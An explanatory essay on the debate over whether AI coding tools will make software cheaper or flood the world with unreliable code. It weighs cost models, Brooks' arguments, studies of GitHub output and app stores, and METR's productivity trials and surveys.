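# Why people disagree about whether AI will make software cheaper, and what the quality of existing software has to do with it

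## Two predictions about cheap software

For most of the history of software, people wrote it by hand, which was slow and expensive. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and code and can generate both, now do much of the writing. Observers draw two predictions from this. One is that software will become far cheaper, so people will make much more of it and for much smaller needs. The other is that unreliable software will multiply. Both could come true, and some well-known programmers expect them to, but most people think one is much more likely and argue as if it ruled out the other.

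### Cheaper software, and more of it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI tools for writing software. In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that software will become "cheap, maybe essentially free", NewsX reported. A program costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, so companies write programs that suit millions of people and spread the cost of writing over all of them. Amodei thinks companies may no longer need those millions of users. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic that also sells AI tools for writing software. In July 2025 he spoke of "intelligence too cheap to meter" and said that AI had already changed what it means to write software, Fortune (2025) reported.

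A year before Amodei spoke, the software researcher Geoffrey Litt described what this would mean for users, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025). If code became a hundred times cheaper, he argued, people would often build programs that they now buy. They would own tools they could alter, whereas today they all rent copies of the same app.

Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, thinks the world is nowhere near having all the software it could use, whether for individuals, for companies or for the machines that replace older mechanical devices. He wrote *Death of Software. Nah* (2026) in response to investors who had decided that language models would take over the software business. His evidence is historical. People expected the personal computer to replace the data center, but they connected their PCs to data centers, which grew enormously. A few chosen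 precedents cannot establish a rule, and the essay appeared on the site of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with reason to favor this view. Still, the mechanism he relies on is an old one in economics. In the nineteenth century William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it, because coal became worth using for more things.

The phrase "cheaper software" tends to blur two claims, that each program will cost less and that total spending on software will fall. Because of the Jevons effect, total spending can rise even as each program gets cheaper. Suppose the price of a small program falls to a tenth of what it was. If people then order five times as many, they spend half as much as before. If they order thirty times as many, they spend three times as much.

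### More software that nobody can rely on

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, expects the same abundance but finds it alarming. In *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), on his blog Pluralistic, he argues that what code can do is an asset, but the code itself is a liability because someone has to keep it working. He concludes that a tool that produces 10,000 times as much code as a programmer also produces 10,000 times as many liabilities. He compares AI to asbestos, which builders put into walls and later generations had to deal with.

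The multiplication is rhetorical, since it works only if each new line is as hard to maintain as each old one. Dan Shapiro disputes that assumption in *This is a Time of Technical Deflation* (2026). "Technical debt" is the future work created when a change meets today's need in a way that makes later changes harder. Shapiro points out that this debt is owed in work and that the price of work is falling, so cleaning up a messy program costs less than it ever has. People may still not bother to do it.

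In *Vibe-Coded AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026), Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims cites people in the software industry who complain that coders now ask an AI for a system instead of doing the hard work of designing and testing one. By May 2026, the problem was large enough that GitHub, the main site where programmers share open-source code, introduced new policies and features to combat it.

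In *The rise of industrial software* (2025), Chris Loy expects a flood of "disposable software", which its makers never intend to own, maintain or understand for long. Loy compares this to cheap printing, which led to paperback genre fiction, and industrial farming, which led to junk food. In Loy's view, this happens even if nobody is careless, because once production is cheap enough, low-quality goods bring the most volume, margin and reach. Loy's larger concern is who will maintain programs that have no real owner. The marketing writer Seth Godin also expects an explosion of disposable software, which he compares to the paper cup, but in *Disposable software* (2026) he treats it mostly as a fact for businesses to plan around.

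Loy's analogies have a weak point, since good food survived junk food, and Loy concedes that handmade clothes survive alongside factory ones. Dave Griffith replies in *Eight Software Markets That AI Will Transform Differently* that Loy treats software as a single commodity when it is several, and that cost and quality are likely to change differently in each. A game for one's children, for example, has little in common with the control system of a power station.

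Some people make both predictions at once. Kent Beck, a programmer known for promoting writing tests before code, does so within a few lines of *Programming Deflation* (2025). He expects every small business to become a software company and most of the resulting code to be terrible. He compares this to publishing, which was expensive in 1995 and then became free. People published far more, much of it awful and some of it revolutionary. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, predicted a "slopacolypse" of code that is almost right, according to The Decoder. He also called the move to AI coding a "net huge improvement" and could hardly imagine going back.

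### How people make software

The first stage of making software is the specification, a statement of what the program should do. In *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026), Fang-Pen Lin, a programmer for more than two decades, uses a login page to show how much this stage involves. An LLM can build "a login page" at once because it was trained on countless examples, but the request leaves nearly everything undecided, including the color of the button and whether users must prove their identity a second time, and if so, whether with a fingerprint, a hardware key or a code sent by email. Each decision rules out some of the programs that would have fit the original request.

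Lin applies a principle from information theory, that nobody can convey a message in fewer bits than the information it contains. A short request can therefore specify a program fully only where shared conventions fill the gaps. Asking for a payment page like that of a well-known company works because the model has already learned what that page looks like. Where the product departs from convention, someone has to supply the missing detail in plain English, tests or code.

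Programmers then write the code, saving each change as a "commit". They also write tests, small programs that run the code and check that it gives the expected result. When a change seems ready, its author submits it as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it by reading the code and looking for mistakes. From personal experience alone, Lin rates the difficulty of reading another person's code at 10, thinking a problem through at 6 and writing the code at 3. If those ratings are right, a tool that reduces writing but adds reading can leave a programmer worse off, unless something else shortens the review.

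Maintenance begins once a version is released to users. Developers repair faults, add features and adapt the program when the systems around it change, and they repeatedly return to the specification to do so. Maintenance also grows as a program gains users. A site with a hundred visitors a day can crash without much consequence, while a site with ten million daily users has to protect their data, stay fast under load, obey the privacy laws of many countries and keep supporting old features that some of them still need. Lin believes, from a practitioner's experience rather than measurement, that these requirements grow faster than usage.

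### What AI tools do, and how well

AI coding tools differ in how many of these stages they cover and how closely a person supervises them. An autocomplete tool suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The rest of the process stays the same. A coding agent reads a project, edits files, runs tests and revises its work over many steps. With a supervised agent, a person sets the task, reads the proposed changes and decides what to release. An autonomous agent works without supervision, and some companies also let it release code.

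The line between supervised and autonomous use is blurry. "Vibe coding" means asking an agent for a program and accepting the result without reading the code. Willison, an experienced user of these tools, had long insisted that professional work with agents was different. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he admitted with some alarm that the two had started to merge in his own work. A month earlier, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (2026), he had discussed "dark factories", which produce software without people watching, and said that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to testing it.

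Letting an agent release code is less reckless than it first appears, according to developers whom the journalist Clive Thompson interviewed for the New York Times Magazine. Thompson spoke to more than 70 of them, and Willison quotes the argument in *Coding After Coders* (2026). An agent can run code to see whether it works, which it can't do with most of what an LLM writes. This is a safeguard, but only against faults that the tests would reveal.

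Coding agents became dependable quite suddenly in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. With these models, Willison wrote in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), agents went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes a similar change and is by a programmer who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades.

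Models made another jump in mid-2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the first of what Willison calls "Fable class" models in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). Given a goal and suitable tools, such a model keeps trying things until it succeeds. When Willison asked Fable for help with a display glitch in a web browser, it built its own screenshot tool and a small logging server to track down the fault. In the autumn, he told Claude Opus 5.5 that a strategy game it had made was not fun enough. The model spent 12 hours playing it, adding features and adjusting the balance, and he found the result deeply entertaining. By late November, he had concluded that Fable 5.2 could build any software that a person could imagine and describe clearly.

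This is one expert's account of tasks he chose himself. In *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (2026), Willison credits his engineering skill for how quickly he can direct agents. He doubts that people without technical knowledge will produce software good enough for others to use, rather than just for themselves.

### What people mean by cost and quality

Willison's distinction between software for oneself and software for others resolves much of the disagreement, because the two sides often mean different things by "cost". It can mean the expense of producing code that runs, which Lin agrees has fallen almost to zero for sloppy software. It can also mean the expense of producing a program that strangers can safely depend on, which includes the specifying and checking that Lin describes. David Abram, a developer whom Willison quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) in March 2026, says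 the hardest parts of his job were always understanding systems, finding obscure faults and making sound design decisions, rather than typing. He added that LLMs could solve none of these problems. That was too strong even then, since agents were already repairing complicated bugs, but he is still right about where the effort goes.

A broader meaning is lifecycle cost, which is everything a program costs from first specification to retirement. This is closer to what Doctorow has in mind when he calls code a liability. Two other meanings are the price a customer pays, which depends on competition as well as production, and external cost, which is harm to people other than the maker. Amodei and Doctorow can both be right, because Amodei is talking about the cost of writing a program and Doctorow about the cost of having one.

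"Quality" is just as ambiguous. Programmers distinguish external quality, or how well software serves its users, from internal quality, or how easy its code is to understand and change. Lambda Land's *Two Ends of Programming* (2026) describes a German engineer who answered requests for code review with a phrase meaning "as long as it works". That is a judgment about external quality, and it is sensible for a program that one person will use for one afternoon. But if a team must change a program every week for ten years, tangled code eventually harms users too, because repairs arrive late or break something else.

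People also confuse the quality of the average program with the quality of the best. Beck expects the gap between commodity code and carefully crafted software to widen until software of middling quality disappears. If he is right, the average quality of new programs would collapse, but someone who uses only a few well-maintained ones might see no decline.

Agreeing on what the words mean does not end the disagreement. In *Two views of programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a similar dispute decades ago between people who thought programming was very easy and people who thought it was intrinsically very difficult. He noted that the dispute could be dismissed by saying the two groups meant different things by "programming", but he thought it was worth exploring because whichever view prevailed would shape whom organizations hired, what universities taught and where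 research went.

Something similar may be true of AI and software. In *The two worlds of programming* (2026), the web developer Baldur Bjarnason proposes that both camps expect LLMs to scale up the industry's existing habits but disagree about whether those habits were good. On this view, what people expect from AI depends heavily on how good they think software was before AI coding tools spread.

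## What finished software costs beyond writing code

Both sides accept that code has become cheap to write. How much this lowers the cost of a finished program depends on what share of that cost went to writing code.

### The items on the bill

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, wanted to know when a company would do better to build a program with coding agents than to buy one. They wrote the cost of building a program and running it for T months as a sum:

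Cost of building = B + V + M + (h + m) for each of the T months + λF

B is implementation, the cost of producing code that runs, including fees for any AI model that helps write it. V is verification, the cost of finding out whether the code does what it should. M is migration, the cost of moving over from whatever people used before. h is the monthly hosting bill for the computers that run the program, and m is the monthly cost of the maintenance that keeps it working. λF is the expected cost of failure. A fault with a one-in-a-hundred chance of costing the company $100,000 adds $1,000 to the expected cost, even if it never happens.

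The formula has no separate item for deciding what the program should do, although Lin's login page showed how much work that can be. Part of that work falls under B and part under V, since nobody can check a program without knowing what it should do. The formula also counts the company's losses but not harm to anyone else.

AI has clearly lowered B. According to Malo and colleagues, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks in Aider, a set of coding exercises, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 the following August. They leave open whether better agents also lower V, m and F, and they treat the costs of migration (M) and hosting (h) as unaffected by agents. But agents probably do lower migration costs, since they can write the script that converts old records. Hosting costs could easily rise, because each call a program makes to an AI model while it runs costs money.

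Even B has not fallen as far as the price of a benchmark run suggests, because people ask AI to do more. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people around the world. Among those whose organizations use AI, one in five said running costs had constrained that use. Michael Chui, a co-author, adds that the price per token has fallen but the number of tokens used has risen faster, which is the Jevons effect again. In EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026), a poll of 534 American executives, 82% of those whose organizations invest in AI said they worried about token costs.

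The Craft suite, an open-source project that Malo and colleagues followed, illustrates the gap between the cost of writing code and the cost of finishing software. In October 2026, its contributors produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days for 12 programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. At least 61% of the commits listed an AI as co-author. The project's own roadmaps listed all 12 programs as alpha or earlier, and the median program as 50% ready for real work.

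### Why one cheap stage saves little

Suppose that writing code makes up 30% of what a program costs, and that AI makes this part ten times cheaper. A program that used to cost $100 would then cost $73, with $3 for code and $70 for everything else. Making the code free would save only $3 more.

If a stage accounts for a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, the total falls by s × (1 − 1/k). The share matters more than the speedup. Writing code might account for 80% of the cost of a small script for one person's use, so making it ten times cheaper would cut the total by 72%. This largely explains why someone who builds tools for themselves and someone who runs a payment system can use the same agent and form opposite impressions of how much it saves.

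AI could also raise or lower the remaining $70. If $20 of that is for checking, and AI produces so much code that checking costs 50% more, the total rises from $73 to $83 and more than a third of the saving is lost. But if AI could halve the $70, that alone would save $35, more than making the code free would. So the case for very cheap software depends more on modest improvements in the stages after coding than on further gains in coding.

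Brooks (1987) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that the hard part of building software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He divided the difficulties of software into "essence", the interlocking ideas that make up a program, such as what data it holds and what should happen in each case, and "accidents", which come from the tools of the day. He thought the great advances up to then had removed accidents. Programming languages closer to human notation, for example, freed people from thinking about the machine's individual memory locations, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He predicted that no single development in the following decade would bring a tenfold gain. Removing accidental work could do that only if it took up at least nine-tenths of the effort, and he doubted that it did.

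A programmer's blog post from April 2026, *Let's talk about LLMs*, cites a rule of thumb from a book by Brooks that coding takes one-sixth of the time on a software task. If that is right, AI that eliminated coding time would save at most a sixth of the total. The blogger doubts that removing all the remaining accidental work, meaning work that isn't inherent to the problem, would even double productivity in mature kinds of programming.

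Brooks was wrong to doubt that "automatic programming", which means generating a program from a description of the problem, could work outside a few tidy areas such as sorting. Language models now do it routinely. That removes his reason for thinking such tools would stay marginal, but it does not change the arithmetic, which depends only on how much of the work the tools leave untouched.

That share may be smaller than Brooks thought. He argued in his essay that clients don't know what they want until they have tried a version of it, so one of his remedies for the essential difficulty was to build quick prototypes and revise them. Prototypes were expensive in 1987. If an agent can make one in an afternoon, a client can try five before settling on one, so cheap code also reduces the cost of deciding what to build.

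### Whether agents can do the checking

The other reply to Brooks is that agents now run tests and review changes as well as write code, so the stages that were supposed to stay expensive may get cheaper too. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing each other's code, and a change often waits more than a day for its first useful comment. Monperrus argues that companies gain less from this than they think, because human reviewers mostly comment on style and seldom catch deep errors in logic. An agent can read the complete file, its history and all the tests, while a person sees only the changed lines. He thinks the worst arrangement is to require human review of code that agents write, because the queue grows as coding speeds up and tired reviewers approve whatever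 looks right. He would let independent agents approve routine changes and have people review risky changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

Monperrus reports no new experiment, and he concedes that a model may overlook the same mistakes it tends to make. He proposes having several different models review each change and requiring them to agree. By his own figures, ending human review would free only 10 to 15% of developers' hours, so it would save less than it seems. It would also remove the waiting time, which matters more to a company in a hurry than to one mainly concerned with cost.

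The evidence for his point about the queue is stronger. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and the average pull request was two and a half times as large. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than code written by people.

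Using AI to review code has not obviously shortened review queues. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers in the summer of 2026 at a large company where AI tools were widely available. Those who used AI for reviewing were no less likely to struggle with the volume of reviews. This is only a correlation, and it could hide a real benefit if developers with the longest queues were more likely to turn to AI. The survey also asked whether developers now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, which Brooks would have counted as an essential part of the work. Of those who answered, 56% said they do and 15% disagreed.

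*Let's talk about LLMs* adds the case of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites, and had agents review the code and respond to each other's comments. The first public version reportedly had security holes and could not run even the standard starter application. The agents had worked feature by feature and copied the matching tests, but they left out some of the odd tests that the original programmers had added over the years. In terms of the formula, those old tests held a large part of V, which the rebuild skipped. This early failure shows that two agents working from the same incomplete list of requirements will miss the same things, though it doesn't show that agents can't review code.

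### How much of the extra code becomes software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of what happens between writing code and releasing it. The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, on who used which AI tool. GitHub records each stage of a project, so they could count lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases separately.

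Programmers often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy, so comparing their output before and after would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active and was also active on the matching date one year earlier. They used records from the earlier year because by 2025 many people who seemed not to use AI were using it privately. They then measured how much each person's output changed from their own earlier average, focusing on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial excitement had passed.

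The table shows the estimated increase at each stage. The last column adds the effect of autonomous agents to that of the other tools.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
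| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

A developer with all the AI tools makes nearly three times as many commits (saved changes to code) as before but releases only 30% more software. To see whether busy spells explained the gains, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting gain in commits, while people who took up Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy spells or from general growth on GitHub between the two years, most of the gain from AI agents would remain.

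The headline figures have several limitations, though. The last column adds together estimates from different groups of people, and the autocomplete users were working in 2022. The averages give every developer equal weight, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Supervised agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers and by 217% among the least active, so total output must have risen by less than the average. The figure for releases covers only developers who had released something shortly before, a minority of the sample. It also leaves out autonomous agents, which at the time could not release software themselves, and combines products with very different results. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, and hardly at all among users of the two rival agents. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether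 Claude Code was better or attracted better programmers.

Demirer and colleagues explain why the gains shrink by estimating an "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily more of one ingredient can make up for a shortage of another. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity. Car bodies and wheels have an elasticity of zero, since a factory with a thousand bodies and four wheels can finish only one car. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that turns it into the next, which is much closer to car bodies and wheels than to butter and margarine. The 27% example assumed an elasticity of zero, because every program in it needed a fixed amount of each kind of work.

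An elasticity this low puts a ceiling on what more code can achieve. In their model, when the output of one stage grows by a factor A, the output of the next grows by

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where 0.75 is their estimate of how strongly each stage depends on the one before, and the exponents follow from the elasticity. When A becomes infinite, the first term vanishes and the formula gives 1.59. So unlimited code would raise the number of finished files by 59%. Applying the formula four more times to get from files to releases leaves a gain of about 9%. Autocomplete, which only tripled the amount of code, had already achieved about that much. On this model, an infinitely fast autocomplete tool would have added almost nothing further.

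The model is crude, as its makers acknowledge. They fitted it to the autocomplete figures alone, assumed every stage behaves alike, and held human effort at later stages fixed, although a programmer who saves an hour on coding can spend it on reviewing. The model is also of little use for predicting the effects of tools that help with the later stages directly. Supervised agents did better than it predicted for files, commits and pull requests, probably because they help with those stages too.

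The bottleneck is moving from writing code to merging, releasing and maintaining it. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits jumped when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The developers in the study adopted their agents during 2025, and the data end in March 2026, before the release of the Fable models that impressed Willison, so the gains are probably larger now at every stage. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releasing to narrow if AI takes over more of the later work. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Demirer recommends making teams smaller and moving people to the end of the process, where they can merge, release and maintain what the agents write.

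### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's store had been adding 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month, and added about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. A long decline in new apps in Google's store stopped and partly reversed, while the number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not change.

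People did not use more new software as a result. The total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The extra apps may be worse. AI makes it easy to publish an app, but testing, polishing and adjusting it to what people want still takes human work, and easier coding may also lead people to build weaker ideas. Or the apps may be as good as ever but go unnoticed, because space in search rankings and people's attention don't grow with the number of apps. Only the first explanation supports pessimism about quality,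 but both are a problem for anyone hoping to earn a living from cheaply made software.

The study does not measure quality directly. It relies on ratings and downloads, which are a poor guide to how much a free app is worth to its users, and it covers barely a year of agent use. It also leaves out the software that companies write for internal use. It is a weak test of Litt's prediction that people will build their own tools, because a scheduling app that one family relies on every day may never appear in a store, and if it does, its few downloads would make it count as a failure.

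### Buying or building

Cheap code might matter most for software that companies build for their own use, because they don't need to attract customers. Brooks thought the most radical way to cut the cost of software was to buy it instead of building it, since a vendor can divide the cost of development among many buyers. He attributed the rise of packaged software to custom programs becoming more expensive relative to computers. In 1960, a company that had spent $2 million on a machine could justify $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s an office machine cost $50,000, so companies bought a standard package and adapted their payroll procedures to it. Coding agents could reverse this shift by making custom programs cheaper.

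Malo and colleagues compare the cost of building software with the cost of buying it, which includes the monthly price, the work of connecting the product to other systems, administration and the cost of being locked in to one vendor. In an invented example, a team of 20 pays $12 each a month for a program that records their screens. Over three years, subscriptions come to $8,640 and setup and administration add $360, for a total of $9,000. The table compares this with the cost of building a simpler version that does only what the team needs.

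| Cost over three years | Written by hand | Code ten times cheaper | Checking and maintenance also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Verification | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Migration | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Hosting | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Maintenance | $4,500 | $4,500 | $2,250 |
| Expected cost of failure | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $29,900 | $11,900 | $8,150 |

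Cheap code cuts the cost of building by 60%, but the team should still buy the software. Building becomes the better choice only once checking and maintenance get cheaper too, and then only by a small margin. The vendor can also use coding agents, and may respond by lowering its price. Malo and colleagues therefore expect customers to start by building narrow, self-contained tools, well before large or closely regulated systems.

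Some companies already use coding agents to make software they would otherwise have bought. In the McKinsey survey, conducted in May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organization had passed up at least one software purchase for this reason. The figure was 41% in technology companies and 17% in the public sector. The survey did not cover how much money was involved or whether anyone still uses the replacements, and an organization counted even if it had passed up only a single feature. In the EY poll, 87% of executives at organizations investing in AI said they were piloting or already using AI-built software of their own, and 72% of the same executives said problems with such software were slowing them down. EY advises companies on managing AI, so it has a reason to publicize both numbers.

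Most of what people build does not replace paid software. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 13,338 respondents described the software their organizations make for themselves. Small scripts were the most common kind, at 77%, and only 18.6% of respondents said they were replacing paid vendors.

National figures show no move away from buying software. According to Malo and colleagues, purchased packages rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The survey and the national accounts can both be right. The accounts stop in 2025, and agents became dependable only at the end of that year. The survey counts decisions, many of them perhaps small, while the accounts count dollars. The accounts also value software that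 a company writes for itself by what it pays its developers, so if two programmers build five times as many internal tools on the same salaries, the official figure does not change.

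## How much faster programmers work with AI

The most direct way to measure how much time AI saves is to give a tool to only some programmers and time everyone on the same task. Sida Peng and colleagues did this in 2023 with GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool, and the programmers who had it wrote a simple web server in 56% less time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues report a 21% time saving from a similar trial inside a company.

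*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) argues that these trials provide little evidence about ordinary work. Peng's programmers could see the tests their web server had to pass, and the model had probably seen many such servers in training. Other researchers studied programmers in their normal jobs and found that AI raised output by 14 to 51%, counted in lines of code, commits or pull requests. But those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code that does the same thing, and a programmer may split one change into several.

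### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

Becker and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, designed a trial that used real work, and each task was defined before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

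Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers chose their own tools, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were among the best available between February and June 2025.

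The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. With AI they took 19% longer. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longer than others, and misjudged only the effect of AI. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

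Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what developers needed to know to change them well was not written down. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

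Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A better objection is that 16 people working on mature projects they know very well are an unusual group, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. They thought AI might well save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might save time even for developers like these.

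### The second trial

Better models arrived within months. In August 2025, METR began another trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and it published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger. The 57 developers took on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Trial | Developers | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
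|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. However, METR puts little trust in the figures and says they probably understate how much time AI saved.

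The main problem with METR's study was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because the study would have randomly barred them from using AI on half their tasks. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

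Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour, which saves 26% of the total time. If the developer keeps those two jobs out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline to take part. Some developers who did take part ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

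The refusals show that developers had grown more confident in AI, since people who turn down paid work because they would have to do half of it without AI must think it helps them a great deal. That confidence may not have been justified, because the developers in the first trial also thought AI helped them and were wrong, and the refusals left METR unable to check. After talking to the developers, METR thinks AI probably did save them more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much.

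### Measures that do not need volunteers

In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti and colleagues studied code that people had already published. They trained a program to recognize Python functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) written by AI, and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly output, measured in contributions of code, by 3.6%.

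If AI writes 29% of the functions and output rises by 3.6%, most of its code must replace code that people would have written anyway. Developers may have spent the time they saved on something else, which would not appear in commit counts. The 3.6% rise is much smaller than the near tripling of commits that Demirer and colleagues found among users of all the AI tools, but their study measured people who had taken up agents, while this one averages over everyone, including people who barely use AI. This study's data must also come almost entirely from before November 2025, when agents became dependable, because the paper appeared online in January 2026.

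In their Science study, Daniotti and colleagues found that experienced developers gained from using AI, while people early in their careers had no significant benefit. Earlier studies had tended to find the opposite. The result also seems to conflict with the METR trial, in which very experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. But the senior developers in the Science study were more likely to branch out into kinds of software that were new to them, while those in the METR trial worked on code they knew very well and slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. Perhaps AI helps most when a skilled programmer is working on unfamiliar software.

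In July 2026, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much more Anthropic's staff were getting done, starting from the company's report that they were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of their job, so Kwa used standard economic assumptions about how it combines with other work, and calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which pessimists about quality deny. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

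In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the broader question of how fast the company's models are improving. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also concerns one company's research output, which depends on computing power and ideas as well as programming. Still, it suggests that at least one group of very capable programmers, with the best tools, is getting a lot more done.

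### What programmers report

Surveys are cheap and cover far more people than trials, but they record how fast people feel they work. The first METR trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR (2026) tried to make a survey more informative by asking about speed and value separately. Between February and April 2026, it questioned 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

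The gap arises because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered to do. Suppose a programmer's usual 40 hours of work takes 30 hours with AI. The programmer spends the other ten hours having AI build charts and small tools that would have taken 60 hours by hand but are worth only as much as five hours of normal work. The programmer has done 100 hours' worth of manual work in 40 and can honestly report being 2.5 times as fast, but the week's work is worth only about 12% more than before.

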